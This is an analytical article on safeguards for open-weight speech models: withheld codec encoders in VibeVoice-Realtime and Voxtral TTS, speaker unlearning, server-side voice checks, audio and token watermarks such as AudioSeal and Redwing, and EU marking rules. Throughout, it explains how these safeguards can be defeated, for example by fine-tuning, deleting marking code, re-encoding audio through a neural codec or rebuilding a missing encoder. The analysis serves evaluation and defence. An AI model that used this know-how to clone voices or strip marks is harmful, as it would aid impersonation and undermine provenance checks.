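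Ordinary modification is a greater threat to Moshi's voice limit than to Spirit LM's. A company that fine-tunes Moshi on recordings of its staff also trains it on their voices, even if it only wants to teach the model about its products. Harmless training data can weaken refusals, and it could weaken this limit in the same way. The company should repeat the voice test after any retraining. Someone who wants to remove the limit doesn't need to replace any component, because the codec already represents the voice they want.

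### Ready-made voices without the encoder

Many text-to-speech models clone a voice by continuing a recording. An encoder turns a few seconds of someone's speech into codes, the model generates more codes for new words in the same voice, and a decoder turns these into sound. If the developer publishes everything except the encoder, users can generate speech but can't add a new voice. The developer supplies some voices that it has already encoded.

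Microsoft took this approach with VibeVoice-Realtime in December 2025, three months after withdrawing the code for VibeVoice-TTS. The model card, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, lists three measures against misuse. Two are the spoken disclaimer and watermark that Microsoft had also claimed for VibeVoice-TTS. The third, listed in place of VibeVoice-TTS's request logging, is the removal of the "acoustic tokenizer" so that users can't make their own voice embeddings. Microsoft must mean the encoder half, because the model needs the decoder half to produce sound.

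Microsoft said it supplied the voices in encoded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to let speech start sooner. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to contact the company. Later in December, Microsoft announced experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 more English voices.

Leaving the encoder out of the download remains a safeguard after changes that would remove others. cstr wrote a program that runs VibeVoice-Realtime without Python. cstr describes the supplied voices as pre-computed caches, which hold the internal state that the language model would otherwise have to compute from a voice sample. A programmer who rewrites the inference code can't accidentally restore the encoder, because the download never included it.

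The published weights can still clone voices. In the model card, Microsoft reports that VibeVoice-Realtime scored 0.695 for speaker similarity when imitating voices from LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2 and 0.662 for Voicebox, two other voice-cloning systems. Users therefore lack only the component that would supply a new voice.

The restriction on the newer model does little to prevent impersonation, because impersonators may be able to use the smaller VibeVoice-TTS model instead. Microsoft still offers that model, which clones voices from recordings.

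### Voxtral TTS

Mistral AI, a French company, uses the same approach for Voxtral TTS. It released the model on March 26, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases open weights speaking AI model Voxtral TTS* (2026).

The complete model described in Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* has a language model with 3.4 billion weights, a component with 390 million that fills in acoustic detail, and a codec with 300 million. The user supplies a text and a voice recording of 5 to 25 seconds. As little as three seconds may be enough, according to company claims reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices*.

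Mistral disabled cloning from a recording by leaving the codec's encoder out of the downloadable version. If the encoder and decoder are about the same size, the encoder makes up less than 4% of the model.

| | Mistral's hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Preset voices, and new ones from a recording | 20 preset voices |
| Codec | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Commercial use | Yes, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters | Not under the public licence |

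Mistral AI's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, advertises "easy adaptation to new voices" but sends people who want this to the company's online AI Studio. Mistral AI's download page, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, has an eight-gigabyte file of weights and a folder of voice embeddings. Giving the downloaded model a recording produces an error about missing encoder weights, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide for the software that Mistral recommends for running the model.

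The Decoder's headline presents Voxtral as an open-weight model that clones voices, but the article doesn't mention that the downloadable copy can't clone a voice from a recording. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* does mention this. It also reports that listeners preferred Voxtral's clones 68.4% of the time over those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. That result comes from Mistral's own tests of an ability that the company left out of the download.

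Mistral doesn't explain in the model card why it held back the encoder. It may have wanted to prevent misuse, but it also has a commercial reason, because it sells access to the complete model. Slator notes that, unlike the public licence for this model, the licence for earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use. Mistral has kept voice cloning on its own servers, where it can refuse a recording or close an account.

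### What withholding the encoder costs

A missing encoder also makes fine-tuning harder. To train the model on a new voice, someone first has to convert recordings into the codes the model uses, which is the encoder's job. This makes it somewhat harder to deliberately remove the limit on voices. It also obstructs legitimate users, such as a community that wants to add its own accent or a person who is losing their voice and wants to preserve it.

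Those users depend on the developer to add voices. Microsoft accepts requests, and Mistral offers customisation through its platform. Kyutai supplies a library of voices for two text-to-speech models, Kyutai TTS 1.6B and Pocket TTS, and invites people to donate their voices or suggest recordings with a permissive licence. A developer may publish such a library for convenience, so the library doesn't prove that users can't create voices themselves. But it can widen the choice of voices with the speakers' consent.

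Withholding the encoder suits models that only read text aloud, since a model that takes speech as input needs an encoder. Moshi uses the same codec to encode the user's voice and its own, so Kyutai couldn't have withheld the encoder without leaving Moshi unable to process speech. Spirit LM avoids the problem because its speech encoder passes on little about the speaker. The developer of a new model could combine the two ideas by publishing an encoder that captures words and mood and withholding a separate one that captures voices.

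### Removing particular speakers

Speaker unlearning changes a model so that it no longer imitates particular people. The model can still clone everyone else's voice, so the method protects only people the developer knows about.

Deleting a person's recordings from the training data doesn't prevent a model from cloning their voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), which instead retrains a finished model to avoid imitating a list of specific people. Given a recording of someone on the list, the retrained model should read the text in a random voice. The training examples come from the original model, which produces varying voices when it receives text without a recording.

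TGU balances two goals in one formula:

total loss = 0.2 × L_remain + 0.8 × L_forget

L_forget is high when the model fails to produce a random voice for a listed speaker, and L_remain is high when it imitates anyone else badly. Training minimizes the total. Kim and colleagues chose random voices because a consistent disguise, such as a fixed change in pitch, would be easy to reverse.

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) tested TGU against their own method, TruS. They used F5-TTS, a text-to-speech model that clones voices, and treated ten speakers from its training data as having opted out. A speaker-recognition model then scored how similar the output was to each person's real voice.

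| Version of F5-TTS | Training time on two graphics processors | Similarity for opted-out speakers | Similarity for other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None added | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuned only on other speakers | 52 hours | 0.656 | 0.654 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 48 hours | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| TGU | 430 hours | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| TruS | None added | 0.477 | 0.678 |

Fine-tuning the model only on other speakers had almost no effect on its ability to imitate the ten. Sample-Guided Unlearning, a simpler method from Kim and colleagues, suppressed their voices most but also made the model much worse at imitating everyone else. TGU took 430 hours and reduced similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison to promote a competing method and had to adapt TGU to a model it was not designed for, so TGU's developers might have obtained better results.

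TruS works while the model is running and doesn't change the weights. It compares the model's internal activity for an opted-out speaker with the average for 30 other people, and the difference gives a direction associated with that speaker's identity. At selected points in the model, TruS then reduces the activity along that direction:

x′ = x − 1.2 × (x · s) × s

Here x is the original activity, s is the direction (scaled to length one) and x · s measures how much of the activity lies along s. A factor of 1 would remove that part exactly, and 1.2 subtracts slightly more. TruS also worked for ten people who weren't in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.668 to 0.488. The speech became somewhat less accurate for them, with the word error rate rising from 2.03% to 3.26%.

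A score of 0.477 still indicates considerable resemblance. The score comes from a speaker-recognition model, so it doesn't measure whether a friend or relative would be fooled. F5-TTS also generates sound differently from language models such as Moshi, which predict one token after another, so the results may not carry over to them.

### An opt-out list after publication

TGU puts the limit in the weights, so it should still work when someone runs an unmodified copy or moves the model to another program. Fine-tuning on recordings of the person could restore the model's ability to imitate them, and experience with refusals gives little reason to expect the limit to resist this well. TruS is in the inference code, so a user can delete it or lose it when rewriting that code.

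TruS creates another problem for a developer that publishes weights. It recognises people who have opted out by keeping a set of their speaker embeddings. A hosted service can keep this set private, but for TruS to work in a downloaded copy, the developer would have to give every user the embeddings, which describe the voices of the people who asked not to be cloned.

People also opt out after a model's release. A hosted service can add a name to its opt-out list the same day, but downloaded copies keep the old list. Speaker unlearning therefore suits hosted services much better than published weights.

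### Checking each output on a server

A hosted service can also check the voice the model produces. OpenAI described such a check for GPT-4o in 2024. A separate classifier compares the speech with the approved voice during generation, and the service blocks speech that doesn't match. The model may still start to imitate someone, but the service can stop the audio before much of it reaches the user.

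Défossez and colleagues made a similar comparison in their consistency test, but on finished conversations. A service that made this comparison during a conversation could interrupt many of the rare cases in which Moshi's voice moved towards the user's.

OpenAI can enforce the check because it runs the model on its own servers, where the sound has to pass through the classifier before the user can hear it. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can take the sound straight from the vocoder or decoder, and nothing in the weights can force them to run a second program. Kyutai's index of generated audio, which could help identify recordings made by Moshi, has the same limit. Défossez and colleagues note that indexing works only where they have access to the machine that generates the sound, as they do for their demo.

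A developer could include a voice check in its inference code. The check would survive in unmodified copies, but someone who wants to clone voices would delete it. A company whose callers might try to manipulate the model would have reason to keep it, as it would the SPIRIT defence against inaudible noise.

### How much effort do these limits add?

People can get around voice limits by replacing a part of the model or fine-tuning it on a new voice. Without changing the model, they can also use a separate voice-conversion tool, which makes recorded speech sound like a different person. Because the tool works on finished audio, it can even convert speech that has passed a hosted service's check.

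Limiting a single model therefore cannot prevent impersonation in general. It can only stop that model from making impersonation easier. Even this benefit is small while other developers publish models that can clone voices, since a criminal can use one of those instead.

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. A user can delete a filter in minutes, but replacing a missing encoder takes time, computing power and skill in machine learning. Many people who would misuse a convenient cloning tool probably couldn't do this work themselves. But if one person posted a substitute that worked well, everyone else could skip most of that work.

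There is little evidence on how long it takes to work around a missing encoder. *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder*, an undated summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, describes a claimed way to do it. The summary was online by May 25, 2026, 60 days after Voxtral's release. The claim shows that people had started working on the problem within two months, but not that cloning had become easy or that the results were as good as those from Mistral's own service. A fair test would measure how closely the cloned voices match real speakers and how much work an ordinary user has to do for each voice.

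A withheld component can also leak, as the first LLaMA weights did. But Meta had given those weights to outside researchers. Mistral can run its encoder without giving anyone a copy, so a leak should be less likely.

Holding back the encoder also lets Mistral publish it later if the risk turns out to be low. Microsoft couldn't hold back part of VibeVoice-TTS once it had published the model.

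## Do audio watermarks survive publication?

Developers can limit a model's voices to try to prevent imitation. They can also add a watermark, a signal hidden in the model's speech, so that a detector can recognise the speech afterwards if someone misuses the model. Microsoft said it had added a watermark to VibeVoice's speech.

A watermark in a published model's audio can fail in two unrelated ways. Changing the audio after the model produces it, for example by compressing the file, may destroy the mark. Someone may also run the model without adding a mark at all. Most of the experiments below measure how well a mark withstands changes to the audio, but publishing the weights mostly affects whether the audio is marked in the first place.

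That depends on where the developer puts the marking.

| Where the marking happens | How the sound gets its mark | What the user has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code, after generation | A separate program adds a faint signal to the finished sound | The step that calls the program |
| Inference code, during token sampling | The code nudges the model towards certain tokens | The nudging step |
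| Weights of the decoder | The decoder has learned to produce sound that contains the signal | The original decoder |
| Weights of the language model | The model has learned from marked training data to favour certain tokens | Weights that later training hasn't changed too much |

### A mark on the finished sound

AudioSeal, an open-source library from Meta, uses two neural networks. One adds a faint signal to a finished recording, and the other, the detector, gives a recording a score close to 1 when it detects the signal. The developers trained the networks together, distorting the marked recordings before they reached the detector so that it would still work after common changes to the audio.

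Défossez and colleagues tested AudioSeal on Moshi's speech in 2024. They averaged the detector's scores over 1,000 generated recordings in each condition.

| Recording | Average score, 10 seconds | Average score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.0855 | 0.2474 |
| Marked, untouched | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Marked, with added noise | 0.7093 | 0.9019 |
| Marked, after one pass through another neural codec | 0.1101 | 0.2662 |
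| Marked, after one pass through Moshi's own codec | 0.0805 | 0.2404 |

After one pass through Mimi, Moshi's codec, which turns sound into tokens and back, watermarked ten-second recordings scored 0.08, about the same as unmarked ones. One-minute recordings scored 0.24, compared with 0.25 for unmarked recordings of that length. Added noise did much less damage to the watermark, and the detector worked better on noisy recordings when they were a minute long.

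These are average scores, so they don't show how many recordings a detector would classify correctly at a particular threshold. But the averages are so close to those of unmarked speech that no threshold would separate the two well. Défossez and colleagues conclude that this kind of watermark is useless for Moshi.

### Why a codec discards the mark

Mimi encodes every 80 milliseconds of sound as eight tokens, each from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits. A second of uncompressed audio with 24,000 16-bit samples takes 384,000 bits.

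The codec therefore has to discard nearly everything, and its developers train it to keep what matters to a listener. A watermark is supposed to be inaudible, so this training doesn't push the codec to preserve it. The decoder builds a new waveform from the tokens, so anything they don't encode is lost.

Ordinary compression damages watermarks much less. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) report in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* that most audio watermarks survive MP3 compression at 64,000 bits a second, which keeps the waveform close to the original. (A different group developed TruS.) If someone forwards a watermarked voice message as an MP3, the watermark will probably survive.

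Passing speech through a neural codec is less common, but it takes no special skill. Kyutai's *Moshi open-source release* (2024) included the weights of its codec, Mimi, along with Moshi's. According to Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs*, other developers later adopted Mimi, including Sesame for its speech model CSM. A recording can lose its watermark when someone processes it with a neural codec for an unrelated reason.

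### A step that users can leave out

Even a watermark that could survive every codec would be missing if the user's program never added it. Défossez and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image model whose watermark depended on a single line of the published code. They say developers need to make sure, before releasing a model, that its watermarking isn't trivial to remove.

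Watermarking can also stop by accident when someone moves a model to another program. Kyutai itself released Moshi's inference code for three programming frameworks, and code to add a watermark after generation would have to be included in each version.

Kyutai decided against a watermark for its text-to-speech model Kyutai TTS 1.6B. The model card gives two reasons: users of open models can easily deactivate marking, and in Kyutai's early experiments a pass through Mimi removed every watermark that existing text-to-speech systems used. The card has no figures for these experiments, but the AudioSeal results for Moshi are consistent with them. As a safeguard instead, Kyutai restricted voice cloning to a library of ready-made voices, whose embeddings it had computed in advance.

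Other developers advertise watermarks for open speech models. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with embedded watermarking for 25 languages* describes the company's watermark, PerTh, as imperceptible and robust to manipulation. But customers who run the model through NVIDIA's deployment service have to ask Resemble AI for a key to add watermarking. In that deployment, at least, a separate program adds the mark, so "embedded" does not mean built into the model's weights.

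### Marking the choice of tokens

A codec is designed to preserve what its tokens encode, so a watermark in the tokens might survive where a faint signal in the waveform doesn't. Researchers first developed such watermarks for text.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. In a widely used method called KGW, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and the code adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. At a temperature of 1, adding 2 makes each green token about seven times as likely relative to the tokens that aren't on the list. The model still produces sensible tokens, but more of them are green.

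The detector uses the key to reconstruct the list of green tokens and counts how many appear in the recording. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detector examines 500 tokens, which is ten seconds of Moshi's speech if the code marks four of its eight streams of tokens. If unmarked speech used green tokens a quarter of the time, it would contain about 125 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. A recording with 175 would be five standard deviations above that, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

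In some versions, the green list for each token depends on the few tokens before it. This makes the list harder for outsiders to work out, but the detector then needs the exact earlier tokens.

### Why re-encoding breaks the mark

A text detector reads the same tokens the model generated, but a speech detector receives only sound. It has to run the codec's encoder to recover the tokens, and some of them differ from the originals even if nobody has edited the recording.

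Défossez and colleagues measured how often this happens in 1,000 one-minute recordings. Mimi's first token in each time step mostly encodes speech sounds, and the later tokens add progressively finer acoustic detail. The table shows how often Mimi's encoder recovered the original token.

| Change to the sound before re-encoding | First token | Second | Third | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 55.0% | 37.2% | 30.3% |
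| Shifted by 10 milliseconds | 73.1% | 37.6% | 20.6% | 18.2% |
| Shifted by 40 milliseconds | 48.3% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Passed through another neural codec | 74.1% | 40.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% |

Défossez and colleagues also tested a simpler codec, which did better than Mimi, recovering 79.8% of first tokens and 78.3% of second ones from unaltered audio. They link Mimi's lower stability to its training, which rewards speech that sounds right over speech that exactly matches the original waveform. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so an early error spreads. Lee and colleagues later found Mimi even less stable on recordings of people reading aloud, with stability of 72% for the first token and 39% for the second.

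These errors multiply when the green list depends on earlier tokens. If the detector recovers each token with probability p, and the errors are independent, it recovers three in a row with probability p³:

- for p = 0.8, p³ = 0.51
- for p = 0.5, p³ = 0.13

With Mimi's actual rates for unaltered audio, the result is 0.45 for the first token and 0.17 for the second. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Still, for most tokens the detector would check the wrong list, where a token is green only by chance.

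Making the list depend on fewer earlier tokens helps the detector, but Défossez and colleagues warn that it also makes the model much more likely to produce broken, repetitive audio. They regard their attempt as a negative result. They also considered watermarking the words that Moshi writes alongside its speech, but short conversations contain too few words for that, and the detector would need a reliable transcript.

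### Attempts to make token marks last

Défossez and colleagues suggested training a codec so that its tokens stay the same after re-encoding. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, did this for images and then, in a preliminary study, for Moshi. They marked the first four of Moshi's eight streams because a single stream gave the detector too few tokens, while marking all eight added noise from the unstable tokens in the later streams.

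In tests on 12-second recordings of Moshi answering 1,000 prompts, the results were comparable to AudioSeal's. The mark was strong even with the original codec, and the tests showed no significant loss of quality. This is a considerable improvement on the negative result of 2024. Lee and colleagues describe a version that uses the same green list for every token, so the detector doesn't need to recover several tokens in a row. But an outsider who collects enough marked output can work out a fixed list.

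Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, grouped tokens that the codec tends to confuse, without changing the codec itself. If a whole group is green, swapping one member for another doesn't weaken the watermark. They tested the method on Moshi and a music generator and report that it detects watermarked audio even when they allow very few false alarms.

Lee and colleagues got a very different result when they tried the method on Moshi's spoken answers. At a threshold that should in theory give 1% false alarms, it flagged almost all the unmarked answers as marked. They say the method's developers confirmed this. Such a detector would provide no evidence in this setting, however many marked recordings it found. Real speech uses some tokens far more than others, so developers need to set the threshold on real unmarked recordings instead of relying on a formula.

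### Redwing

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a token watermark called Redwing, designed around the substitutions that a codec makes. When the codec Mimi replaces a token, the replacement is usually one of a few others that sound similar.

To learn which tokens these are, Lee and colleagues encoded, decoded and re-encoded 20 hours of recorded speech, counting how often each token came back as each other token. They treated the result as a network in which frequent substitutes have strong links. Then they looked for ways to assign a number to every token so that linked tokens get similar numbers. A good assignment φ makes this sum small:

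½ × Σ W(i, j) × (φ(i) − φ(j))²

Here W(i, j) measures how often tokens i and j replace each other, and the sum covers all pairs. Lee and colleagues kept 16 such assignments for each stream and combined them into a function g, which guides the marking, and a function h, which scores the tokens that the detector recovers.

A secret key supplies a sign b, either +1 or −1, for each stream at every time step. During generation, the code changes the score of each token i:

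new score = old score + 0.7 × b × g(i)

When b is +1, tokens with high values of g become more likely, and when it is −1 they become less likely. At Moshi's usual temperature of 0.8, a token with a value of 1 becomes about 2.4 times as likely relative to one with a value of 0. The detector re-encodes the recording and checks whether the scores of the recovered tokens Y rise and fall with the signs:

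Z = Σ b × h(Y) / √(Σ h(Y)²)

For unmarked speech, the positive and negative terms should roughly cancel, so Z stays near zero. For marked speech, Z grows with the square root of the recording's length, so a recording four times as long scores about twice as high. The detector tries a few small time offsets and flags a Moshi recording if its best score exceeds 2.94.

Redwing has an advantage over a green list when the codec replaces one token with another. Suppose the model picks a token with a value of 2 and the codec returns a similar-sounding one. With a green list, the substitute is green only by chance, but in Redwing its value might be 1.9, so nearly all the evidence of the watermark remains.

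Lee and colleagues also capped the values. Without a cap, the theoretically optimal solution gave rare tokens extreme values, one 217 times the typical size. The code would then have forced or forbidden those tokens whenever they became candidates, and speech quality collapsed before the mark was reliably detectable.

### How well Redwing survives

Lee and colleagues had Moshi answer 600 spoken questions from the data released with *VoiceBench*. They also tested Redwing on two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice3 and MOSS-TTS. They chose thresholds at which each detector flagged at most 1% of a separate set of unmarked recordings. They also made sure Redwing altered the model's choices no more than KGW did. The table shows how many marked recordings the detectors still found after eight passes through a codec.

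| Model | Codec | Redwing | KGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Mimi (its own) | 80.7% | 8.3% |
| Moshi | EnCodec | 85.0% | 16.5% |
| Moshi | SNAC | 93.0% | 63.2% |
| CosyVoice3 | Its own | 84.7% | 9.2% |
| CosyVoice3 | Mimi | 68.8% | 1.2% |
| MOSS-TTS | Its own | 99.8% | 6.2% |
| MOSS-TTS | Mimi | 35.9% | 0.3% |

The codec that Jovanović and colleagues retrained did no better than ordinary KGW in this test, with at most 7.3% detected after eight passes through Mimi. Their own evaluation didn't involve the same repeated passes, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Eight passes are far more than a recording would normally go through.

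The experiment also confirms the 2024 finding about AudioSeal. Its detection rate on Moshi fell from nearly 100% to 0.2% after a single pass through Mimi. The rate then rose to 22.5% after eight passes because each pass raised AudioSeal's score on all recordings, marked or not. By the end, AudioSeal also flagged 10.5% of the unmarked recordings, compared with 0.5% for Redwing. After eight passes through EnCodec, it flagged 82.3% of the marked recordings and 75.3% of the unmarked ones, so the detection rate alone would wrongly suggest that the mark had survived.

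By automatic measures, Redwing has little effect on sound quality. A program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's naturalness gave Moshi's speech 3.15 without a watermark, 3.05 with Redwing and 3.06 with KGW. CosyVoice3's rating didn't change and MOSS-TTS's fell by 0.12. The tests didn't include human listeners, so it is unknown whether people would notice a difference.

Redwing does worse on short recordings. After eight passes through Mimi, it missed 116 of Moshi's 600 answers, and 72 of those lasted four seconds or less. Trimming a recording or changing its speed, both ordinary edits before posting a clip, also removes most of Redwing's signal because the detector's time steps no longer line up with the original ones. Trimming doesn't affect AudioSeal and similar methods, so Lee and colleagues suggest that a system could use both kinds of mark, although they haven't tested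 how the two would interact.

None of this helps if the user doesn't run the marking code, because the published weights produce unmarked speech without it. Redwing marks speech entirely in the sampling step and requires no changes to the model or its codec, so it is easy to add to an existing system. This makes it a good option for a company that hosts a speech model. A developer that ships Redwing with a downloadable model depends on users to keep the marking code, and would also have to ship the secret key, because the code needs it.

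### A mark in the decoder

A developer could instead train the decoder to put the watermark in every waveform it produces, so there would be no separate step to delete. The watermark should survive when someone moves the model to another program with the same decoder weights. It should also survive further training of the language model, which doesn't change the decoder.

For Spirit LM, the natural place for a watermark would be the vocoder, which also limits the model to four voices. Replacing the vocoder would then remove both safeguards, even if the user only wanted a new voice.

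Building the watermark into the decoder can keep the model marking its audio, but the mark would still be a faint pattern in the waveform. A low-bitrate codec would probably discard it, as Mimi discarded AudioSeal's. This is a prediction from how codecs work, since neither Défossez and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a mark of this kind.

Retraining a decoder can also affect how natural its speech sounds. When Lee and colleagues used one of the codecs that Jovanović and colleagues had retrained, Moshi's predicted naturalness fell from 3.15 to 3.04 even without a watermark. With a second version of the codec, which had been trained on distorted audio, the score was 3.16, so the loss is avoidable.

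### A mark in the language model's weights

For text models, researchers have moved the token-nudging step from the code into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing only the model's last layer. That layer is a large table of numbers U, which turns the model's internal state x into a score for every token:

scores = U × x

Before release, the developer adds a second table, ΔW, and publishes only the sum:

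scores = (U + ΔW) × x = U × x + ΔW × x

The last term acts as the nudge. Bakshi and colleagues construct ΔW to select one of several green lists based on the meaning of the text so far. The model produces marked text in any program that runs it, because the scores already include the nudge.

To check a text, the developer compares how likely each token is under the published and original models, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. This works only if the original table stays secret, since anyone with both tables could subtract one from the other. OpenStamp therefore can't protect models whose unmarked weights are already public, such as the existing releases of Moshi and Spirit LM.

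Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on two text models, Mistral and the version of Llama 2 on which Meta built Spirit LM. At a 1% false alarm rate, they detected nearly all marked passages of 200 tokens. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits made no difference. When another language model paraphrased the marked text, they still detected 90.7% of it for Llama 2 and 79.1% for Mistral.

Further training did more damage to the marks. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 2 on a public set of instructions and answers, as many users do, and then tested two kinds of output. They compared OpenStamp with three other methods that put a mark in the weights.

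| Method | News text detected after instruction-tuning | Replies to instructions detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Training on marked text | 95.2% | 9.0% |

All four marks were much weaker in the kind of text the models had just learned to write. Unremovable weakened about as much as OpenStamp. The marks also weakened when Bakshi and colleagues trained the models further on 60 million tokens of ordinary web text, though OpenStamp's did so more slowly than the others.

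This creates a conflict for a model like Spirit LM, because Nguyen and colleagues suggest watermarks and also tell application builders to add safety instruction-tuning. If the watermark were in the language model's weights, that tuning could weaken it without the builder knowing. The builder couldn't easily check, because the detector needs the original weights, which only the developer has.

Bakshi and colleagues didn't test speech. In a speech model, the detector would first have to re-encode the sound into tokens. OpenStamp scores each token based on the ones before it, so re-encoding errors would affect both the token being scored and the context used to score it. Its resistance to paraphrasing is somewhat encouraging, because a paraphrase also replaces many tokens. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning that OpenStamp uses to choose its green list, and when a codec swaps one sound token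 for another, there may be no comparable meaning to preserve.

### Learning a mark from training data

A developer can also mark the recordings used to train a model, so that the published weights tend to produce marked output without any extra code. Défossez and colleagues call this line of research promising and mention a method for audio by San Roman and others. They didn't try it on Moshi and give no figures for how long such a mark lasts.

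The closest durability figures are for text watermarks. The last row of the table above shows a method by Gu and colleagues, who trained a model on the output of another model that used KGW. Compression had almost no effect on the watermark, but after instruction-tuning it was still detectable in an average of only 9.0% of replies, with large differences between repeated runs. If watermarks learned from audio behave similarly, they would last in unmodified and compressed copies but might disappear from a model fine-tuned for conversation.

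In a model like Moshi, the codec turns every training recording into tokens before the language model receives it. This step would probably remove a watermark like AudioSeal's, so the language model could not learn to reproduce it. The developer would need a watermark that the codec preserves.

A token watermark could meet that requirement, but some would be easier for a model to learn than others. A fixed green list is the easiest because it always favours the same tokens, but it is also easier for outsiders to work out. Redwing's signs change at random from one time step to the next, so over a large amount of training data the nudges in opposite directions would largely cancel. Redwing survives codecs best, but it may therefore be among the hardest watermarks for a model to learn.

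### What a detector can conclude

A detected watermark is evidence that a recording came from the watermarked model. The evidence is stronger when the false-alarm rate is lower and when the model produced a larger share of the recordings being checked.

Suppose a detector finds 81% of recordings marked with Redwing and wrongly flags 1% of others. If a website checks 100,000 recordings, 100 of which come from a marked model, the detector flags 81 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only 7.5% of the flagged recordings come from the model. If an investigator checks 100 suspicious recordings, half of which come from the model, the detector flags about 40 correctly and perhaps one wrongly. A detection is therefore much stronger evidence for the investigator than for the website. Lee and colleagues warn that a detection alone shouldn't count as proof of origin.

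People can also add watermarks to sound that no model produced. AudioSeal's watermarking program is public, so someone could run it on a genuine recording to make it look artificial. The watermark therefore shows only that the sound went through the program. A secret key makes forgery harder, but only while it stays secret, which is impossible if the developer includes it in published code.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. A codec may have removed the mark, or the recording may be too short for the detector. The user may have run the model without the marking step, or the speech may come from a model that never had a watermark. If users left Redwing out of half of a model's speech, and the detector found 81% of the other half, it would miss about 60% of the speech overall.

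A bank or a journalist therefore can't assume that a voice without a watermark is human. Kyutai TTS 1.6B, for example, adds no watermark even when unmodified, and its Hugging Face page showed about 151,000 downloads in a month.

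## What do the law and the hosting sites require?

Kyutai chose not to watermark its text-to-speech model, but the European Union, California and China now require marks on synthetic speech in some circumstances.

Each rule binds a particular party, such as the model's developer, a company that uses the model, the site that hosts its files or a person who clones a voice. Most of the rules don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy at home, and the authorities are unlikely to notice if that person breaks one that does.

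### Four duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*) gives providers and deployers separate duties to be open with people who encounter AI or its output. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

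| Duty | Who has it | Example with a speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | A voice assistant that answers a company's phone identifies itself |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Every recording carries a mark, and the public has a way to check for it |
| Tell people when a system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Deployer | A company that sorts callers by the apparent age of their voice tells them so |
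| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | An advertiser that imitates a celebrity's voice labels the recording |

A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to disclose a deepfake, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Microsoft claimed that VibeVoice had both a watermark, which is roughly what a provider needs, and a spoken disclaimer, which is closer to what a deployer needs.

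The Commission also interprets "deepfake" broadly. The imitation must closely resemble its subject and falsely appear authentic, but the subject can be a real person or an invented one who could plausibly exist. An artificial voice that poses as an invented bank employee could therefore count. This matters for models with a fixed voice, which can still make such calls.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It gives providers of systems that were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking output. The other three duties have no transition period. A company that already sold a voice assistant therefore had to make it identify itself from August 2 and has to mark its speech from December 2. Nobody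 has to mark recordings made before August 2.

### Does open-source release avoid the duty?

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50, which requires developers to mark synthetic speech even if they release the model under an open licence such as MIT.

A developer may be able to avoid the marking duty by publishing a model instead of a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Developers of free and open-source components, including models, have no duty to mark anything as long as the components don't amount to an AI system. The Commission only encourages them to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate. These guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of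 Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

Under the AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The difference is clear at the extremes. A file of weights is a model, while a website where visitors type a sentence and hear it read aloud is a system.

Most published speech models are in between, because the developer supplies inference code along with the weights. A programmer can type one command and get a recording, which looks a lot like using a finished system. The developer can argue that the code is a component for other programmers to build on. That argument is weaker if the release includes a demo with buttons and a microphone, as many do.

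If the weights and code of Kyutai TTS 1.6B are only components, Kyutai can keep publishing them without a watermark. Any public service Kyutai runs with the model would be a system, and Kyutai would have to mark the service's output.

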